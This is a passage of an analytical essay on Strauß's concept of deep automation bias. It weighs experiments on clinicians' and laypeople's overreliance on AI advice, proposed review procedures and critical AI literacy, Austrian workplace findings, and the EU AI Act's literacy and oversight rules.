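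Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two types. In weak automation bias, people follow a system without looking at accessible evidence against it. They cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. Wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8 per cent in simple cases, partly because the students checked less. In strong automation bias, people consider the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway, as the pathologists did when they gave up correct judgements. Another example is a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants saw a partner's past behaviour and then decided whether to cooperate. Of those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, but 44 per cent did when they were given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI.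 The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

One objection is that people who are unsure of themselves may be right to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive if it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the user is. This standard is sensible, but one wrong decision can't show that someone trusted the system too much, since even a good system is sometimes wrong. The pathologists' 38 losses against 29 gains are better evidence because they show the result of deferring over many cases.

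The distinction also shows an ambiguity in Strauß's concept. For Jovchevski and colleagues, both types require contrary evidence that the user could realistically have found. In their view, users who have no way to check a system may be powerless, but they are not biased. Strauß uses one term for both situations. However, users of an opaque system sometimes still have evidence to check it against. For example, a radiologist who cannot follow a neural network's calculations can still look at the X-ray.

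### Pressure and inexperience

The evidence that inexperience makes people more vulnerable to automation bias is fairly strong in medicine. The clearest figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

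| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience does not always help. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports that deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered the diagnostic scores even of doctors who had completed a course on AI.

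Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for some of the pathologists' assessments. The pathologists gave up correct judgements about equally often with and without the limit, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. The effort of correcting a mistake may matter more than time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra work, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

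### Does opacity make it worse?

The studies so far support Strauß's account of ordinary automation bias. His concept of deep automation bias adds the claim that opacity and unpredictability make it worse. A direct test would give people the same advice from an opaque system and from one whose workings they could follow. None of the experiments described here does quite this, but several compare AI advice with and without explanations, which is the closest available substitute. If opacity increases overreliance, good explanations should reduce it.

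In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

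In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why. They asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000 and gave them AI advice that was wrong half the time. About half the participants could also see which features of the car had influenced the advice. Afterwards, all 200 rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they held it for the result.

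Matschak and colleagues then estimated how strongly these ratings were linked to giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. With ratings of the AI's competence and responsibility held constant, people who found it more transparent made fewer such mistakes (−0.255). But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent (0.796), and those who thought it more competent made more of these mistakes (0.265), which gives an indirect effect of 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211. A similar path through responsibility gives 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217. The total effect is 0.211 + 0.217 − 0.255 = 0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent made more of these mistakes overall.

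This is a plausible account of how openness can backfire, but weak evidence that it does. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly to justify that choice. The correlation between actually receiving explanations and making these mistakes was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200.

A study of doctors had more encouraging results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists, most of them helped by the language model GPT-4, diagnose 20 cases. Those who received step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who received little more than a diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, about 30 per cent of each group followed the advice, compared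 with 80 per cent of another group, who received five possible diagnoses with short justifications and followed the model's first choice. The format of an explanation therefore seems to matter a great deal, though GPT-4 was wrong on only a handful of cases, and a few unusual ones could have shifted these percentages.

The results may be mixed partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. A radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan, whereas someone who knows little about cars can do less with a list of influential features. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations said they relied on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on it less. Both links were fairly weak and neither shows causation, but they suggest that people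 need access to evidence more than an explanation of the machine.

These experiments cannot refute Strauß, because an explanation doesn't make a neural network transparent. It is usually a simplified approximation or text that the model generated about its answer. Jovchevski and colleagues also list opacity among the possible causes of excessive trust, but they cite no experiment. However, the pilots in 1992 made a serious error by following a simple checklist, so overreliance can be severe without deep learning.

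The evidence on unpredictability points against Strauß. Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from software, fits this finding. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than human judges. A visibly erratic system should therefore lose its users' trust.

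It is uncertain how common such distrust is. Kahn and colleagues report that both of their groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the AI merely confirmed a correct first answer. Kahn and colleagues counted keeping one's answer as rejecting the advice, even though people in these trials had no reason to change theirs. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI, so they should have received AI advice about 1,560 times (702 × 5 × 4/9), which is close to the 1,592 trials used for the percentages.

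Strauß's argument is stronger for errors that users don't notice, because opacity can hide a mistake that would otherwise have warned them.

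## His remedies: human review and critical AI literacy

Strauß considers debiasing useful but insufficient. Debiasing means having engineers find and remove hidden errors that put some groups at a disadvantage. In his April 2021 paper, he describes interview software that rated applicants as better qualified if they sat in front of a bookshelf. An employee who accepts the software's preselection without question will invite fewer applicants who have no bookshelf behind them, and may never learn why.

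The supplier could change the software to ignore the background. Strauß grants that this would reduce the bias from background images, but the software would still use its other criteria, which might be just as irrelevant.

The concession matters more than he suggests. Suppose the software adds five points for a bookshelf and the company interviews everyone who scores at least 60. Of two applicants who would otherwise have 57 points each, only the one with the bookshelf gets an interview. If developers remove the bonus, the two get the same result, which is an improvement even if other faults remain. Developers can also compare how often equally qualified people from different groups get interviews. This can reveal a disadvantage whichever feature causes it, so they don't have to check the features one at a time.

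Such comparisons may require data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment includes a new legal basis for using such sensitive data to detect bias. The drawback, which Strauß's work on privacy makes clear, is that a company may have to hold more sensitive information about applicants to find out whether it treats them fairly.

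Strauß's argument that definitions of fairness contradict each other is stronger. For example, 100 men and 100 women might apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women might have the required certificate. Software that invites these 80 people treats everyone with the certificate alike, but it invites men more often. To invite both groups at the same rate, the company would have to turn down qualified men or invite unqualified women. A calculation can't show whether fairness requires treating certificate holders alike or inviting men and women at the same rate.

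Using software in a new setting is another difficulty. Strauß gives the example of software that allocates resources well in the hospital it was designed for but gives misleading results in a small rural clinic. The developers cannot test it everywhere someone might use it, so people at the clinic have to check it too. He also fears that software that corrects its own bias while running will become even harder to follow. That is a fair objection to systems that keep adjusting themselves, but not to a correction that developers make once and test before release.

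### The four review questions

Strauß proposes regular reviews by people who understand both the system and the work it supports, though they need not be its developers. The reviewers examine the system's inputs, its outputs and what happens as a result, and they ask four questions. The right-hand column below applies these questions to the interview software, with invented findings for illustration.

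| Question | What reviewers ask | Illustration: interview software |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | Can people understand how the system behaves? | The supplier shows only a total score, so nobody can tell why one applicant got 62 points and another 57. |
| Validity | Does the system work correctly and use accurate information? | The same recording gets the same score twice, and the applicants' details are correct. |
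| Plausibility | Do the results make sense to users, and can users trace them? | The same applicant gets five more points in front of a bookshelf. |
| Acceptability | Is the outcome acceptable in this context, including legally and ethically? | Black applicants get fewer invitations than equally qualified white applicants. |

Reviewers go on to the next question only if they have no significant doubt about the current one. Otherwise they call in experts, ideally a board with technical, organisational, legal and ethical skills that inspects the whole system. If the doubt concerns law or ethics, the company should stop using the system until the review is finished. The interview software would go to the board at the first question, and the difference in invitations would be a reason to switch it off.

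If the question about explicability were applied strictly, almost every deep learning system would go to the board. The board could not resolve the doubt, because even developers often cannot explain a particular result. Reviewers therefore need a looser standard, such as whether users can predict what kinds of cases the system fails on. Strauß asks for behaviour that is explicable in a way that suits the context, but he does not say how much explanation is enough.

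Reviewers may also share the bias they are looking for. A personnel manager who associates bookshelves with education may find the scores plausible and answer yes to every question. Strauß recommends more than one reviewer, and frequent in-depth reviews even when nobody has noticed a problem. Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of missing a fault, all three will miss it in 12.5 per cent of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they share a prejudice, the figure stays at 50 per cent. Scoring the same applicant against different backgrounds is a better safeguard because the result does not depend on what the reviewers find plausible.

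The rule about switching a system off depends on people being able to do the work without it. A personnel department can go back to reading applications, but a bank cannot go back to assessing loans itself if it no longer employs anyone who knows how. Switching off a medical system that helps most patients also does harm, and the procedure has no way to weigh that harm against the risk of leaving the system on.

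A more basic gap is that none of the four questions covers what users do with the results. Software that is right 95 times out of 100 could pass the review, and the staff could still accept all five wrong results. A company could measure this automation bias directly by mixing cases with known errors into the normal work and counting how many the staff catch.

### Critical AI literacy

Between reviews, users have to judge individual results themselves, an ability Strauß calls critical AI literacy. In *Don't let me be misunderstood*, published in December 2021, he offered a framework of indicators for detecting mismatches between system and user. He meant it as a practical alternative to ethical debates that give little guidance and to attempts to manage social risks with technology alone.

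His 2024 report *CAIL* adapts the framework for companies. In it, Strauß describes people with critical AI literacy as understanding roughly how a system works and what it is suitable for. They can judge whether a result is correct and plausible, and decide whether to use, correct or discard it, or ask for a further check. He says this does not require programming skills.

The framework has three levels:

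- **Technical:** Users ask where the data come from, whether new data keep flowing in, and which learning method the system uses.
- **Operational:** Users ask the four review questions about a specific use. The question about validity now also covers whether the system is stable and reliable.
- **Legal and ethical:** Users ask whether using AI for this purpose is lawful, legitimate and necessary.

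Separating the levels helps people locate a fault. For example, if the data are sound but the system behaves unreliably, the cause may be a connected program or an unsuitable learning method. If the results are correct but nobody can trace them, the user interface may need improvement. The separation also means that staff don't have to debate human autonomy every time they use an image recognition program. Strauß cautions that if users can answer yes to all four operational questions, they have found no recognisable risk in that use, but the system may still make mistakes. He therefore advises repeating the assessment for different uses.

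Strauß's approach differs from ordinary AI literacy in asking whether using AI is necessary. Researchers usually define AI literacy as the ability to understand AI in order to use it effectively and responsibly. Strauß objects that such definitions take the use of AI for granted, when an informed person may also decide against it. In *Comprehensive AI Literacy*, Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues (2025) similarly want students to be able to "consciously decide not to use AI" for a task. They also criticize people who reject AI by reflex, and they distinguish those who choose not to use it from those who have no access to it.

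A clerk may conclude that an AI program is unsuitable for her work but lack the authority to stop using it. Strauß wants companies to involve works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, before they introduce AI. Austrian law already requires employers to tell the works council which personal data of employees they process automatically. Labour experts told him that employers often overlook this duty and that councils have to demand the information.

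Strauß also asks what role is left for the person who supervises a system. In 2021 he made a human in the loop a precondition of his review procedure. By 2024 he was warning that companies can use the phrase "human in the loop" for an arrangement in which people merely serve the machine. He imagines doctors who only adopt AI diagnoses and correct the errors. He judges such arrangements by people's ability to act rather than by their autonomy, because it is easier to see when people lose the ability to act. It is hard to say whether a program restricts a doctor's autonomy, but a hospital can find out whether she has the time and permission to reject the program's diagnosis.

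Tadimalla and colleagues cite research suggesting that legally requiring a human in the loop may not work and may shift blame to people who cannot control the decision. If a doctor has two minutes for each case, she is responsible for the diagnosis she signs but has no real chance to check it.

### AI in Austrian workplaces

The 2024 report came out of a project on knowledge work that Strauß led from January 2023 to October 2024, with Titus Udrea as a collaborator. The Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, funded the project. Strauß drew on existing studies and statistics and on 12 interviews with experts from fields including journalism, IT, finance, medicine and education. He discussed interim results in two workshops with works council members and labour experts.

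His main finding is a contrast between expert and casual use of AI. In expert use, people who know their field choose a tool for a defined task and take responsibility for the outcome, as doctors do when they use image recognition in diagnosis. In casual use, people apply AI to whatever comes up because it is available. Strauß argues that broader and vaguer uses bring less benefit and are more likely to cause problems. This is plausible, but the radiologists and pathologists in the experiments described earlier had both expertise and a clear task, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

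Casual use of AI often begins without a company decision, because suppliers add AI functions to operating systems and office programs. Strauß mentions Recall, a planned Microsoft function for storing and analysing everything a user did on a computer. When suppliers add AI this way, nobody has defined its purpose, and staff may not know which data it collects. He suggests that companies label AI results internally and consider open-source systems, which could make them less dependent on a few large suppliers.

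Official statistics in the report show that the share of Austrian companies using AI rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024. Strauß adds that its use for automating processes or supporting decisions fell from 32 to 24 per cent. These must be percentages of the companies that use AI, since only a fifth of all companies do. As a share of all companies, this use rose from about 3.5 per cent (0.11 × 0.32) to 4.8 per cent (0.20 × 0.24), though text tools spread faster.

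Companies tend to overlook the extra work of checking. Strauß cites studies in which AI assistants helped programmers write code faster, but the quality of the software suffered. His statement that AI could not generate complete, usable applications is out of date, but faster production still gives people more to check. A company that counts only the hours saved writing code will overestimate the benefit. If it also fills those hours with new tasks, even well-trained staff will have no time to use their critical skills.

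The report's clearest example of a failure is the Berufsinfomat, a ChatGPT-based chatbot that the public employment service AMS built for job seekers. Soon after its release, it turned out to present job recommendations differently to women and men, in line with stereotypes. It also gave wrong or misleading answers, and its website warned people not to enter personal data. AMS promised improvements. Strauß, who relied on press reports, attributes the failure to a lack of clear requirements and says that measures against gender bias during development could have prevented many of the problems.

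Those measures would have been a form of debiasing, so the case does not support a sharp contrast between technical and human remedies. Engineers could have tested whether the chatbot gave women and men the same advice, but someone first had to require this.

All 12 interviewees confirmed that people misjudge AI results, so the problem is probably not confined to one profession. Interviews with 12 selected experts can identify problems and suggest how they arise, but they cannot show how common such misjudgements are or whether opaque systems cause more of them. According to the ÖAW project page, *Technology competence for the constructive use of AI-based technology in companies*, the research started from the assumption that new forms of automation can increase the risk of automation bias. The interviews illustrate that assumption more than they test it. The project also did not compare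 employees who had learned to use the framework with those who had not, so it provides no evidence that critical AI literacy reduces overreliance.

### Does training reduce overreliance?

The closest test is the 2025 trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

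Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the faulty recommendations lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, scores in those cases fell by about twice as much.

The course covered critical evaluation, so the result is a reason not to rely on training alone. But it does not show that training is useless, because every doctor in the trial had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI. Doctors given faulty recommendations saw wrong advice and missed the correct advice that helped the others, so the 14-point difference combines the two effects. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related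 trial with 60 doctors, cannot isolate the effect of training either, because all its participants were trained.

To test whether critical AI literacy works, researchers would have to randomly assign people to take a course or not, give both groups the same mix of right and wrong AI advice, and count how often each group accepts the right advice and the wrong advice. They would need both counts because a course that makes people reject all advice would reduce overreliance but make their decisions worse.

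Checking sources, an obvious skill to teach, can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they replaced their own wrong answer with the model's correct one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when they thought none did. But when the model was wrong, they kept their own correct answer only 35 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported the model, compared with 92 per cent if they didn't.

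The doctors were therefore doing part of what critical AI literacy requires, and many still abandoned correct answers. The figures suggest that a course should teach people to look for evidence against an answer as well as for it. They do not prove that the citations caused the doctors to change their answers, because doctors who already believed the model may have judged its sources more generously.

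Designers can also build this step into the software. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that slow users down to make them think. One is a "reflection machine", which prompts people to reflect on their decision, and the other uses "defeaters", a philosophical term for reasons that undermine a belief. Unlike a course, both tools work at the moment of decision. People in the data-labelling experiment described earlier corrected fewer errors when correction took extra work, so a program should slow down someone who is about to accept its advice, not someone who is trying to overrule it.

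### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses both AI literacy and automation bias. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, they must instead take measures to support its development. As AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains, they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. A&O Shearman calls this an obligation of means, which requires effort but not a particular result. A company could probably meet it with a course like the one in Pakistan, without testing whether its staff notice errors.

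Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI, such as software that selects job applicants. *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI* notes that the European Commission's original draft mentioned automation bias by name. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 kept the term. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on these systems. These people must also be able to override a result or decide not to use the system.

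The power to override a system or not use it at all matches Strauß's idea of critical AI literacy and is probably the more valuable part of the article. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

Most of these oversight duties do not apply yet. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that lets software preselect applicants already has to support its employees' AI literacy, but the AI Act does not require it to give anyone the power to overrule the software until December 2027.
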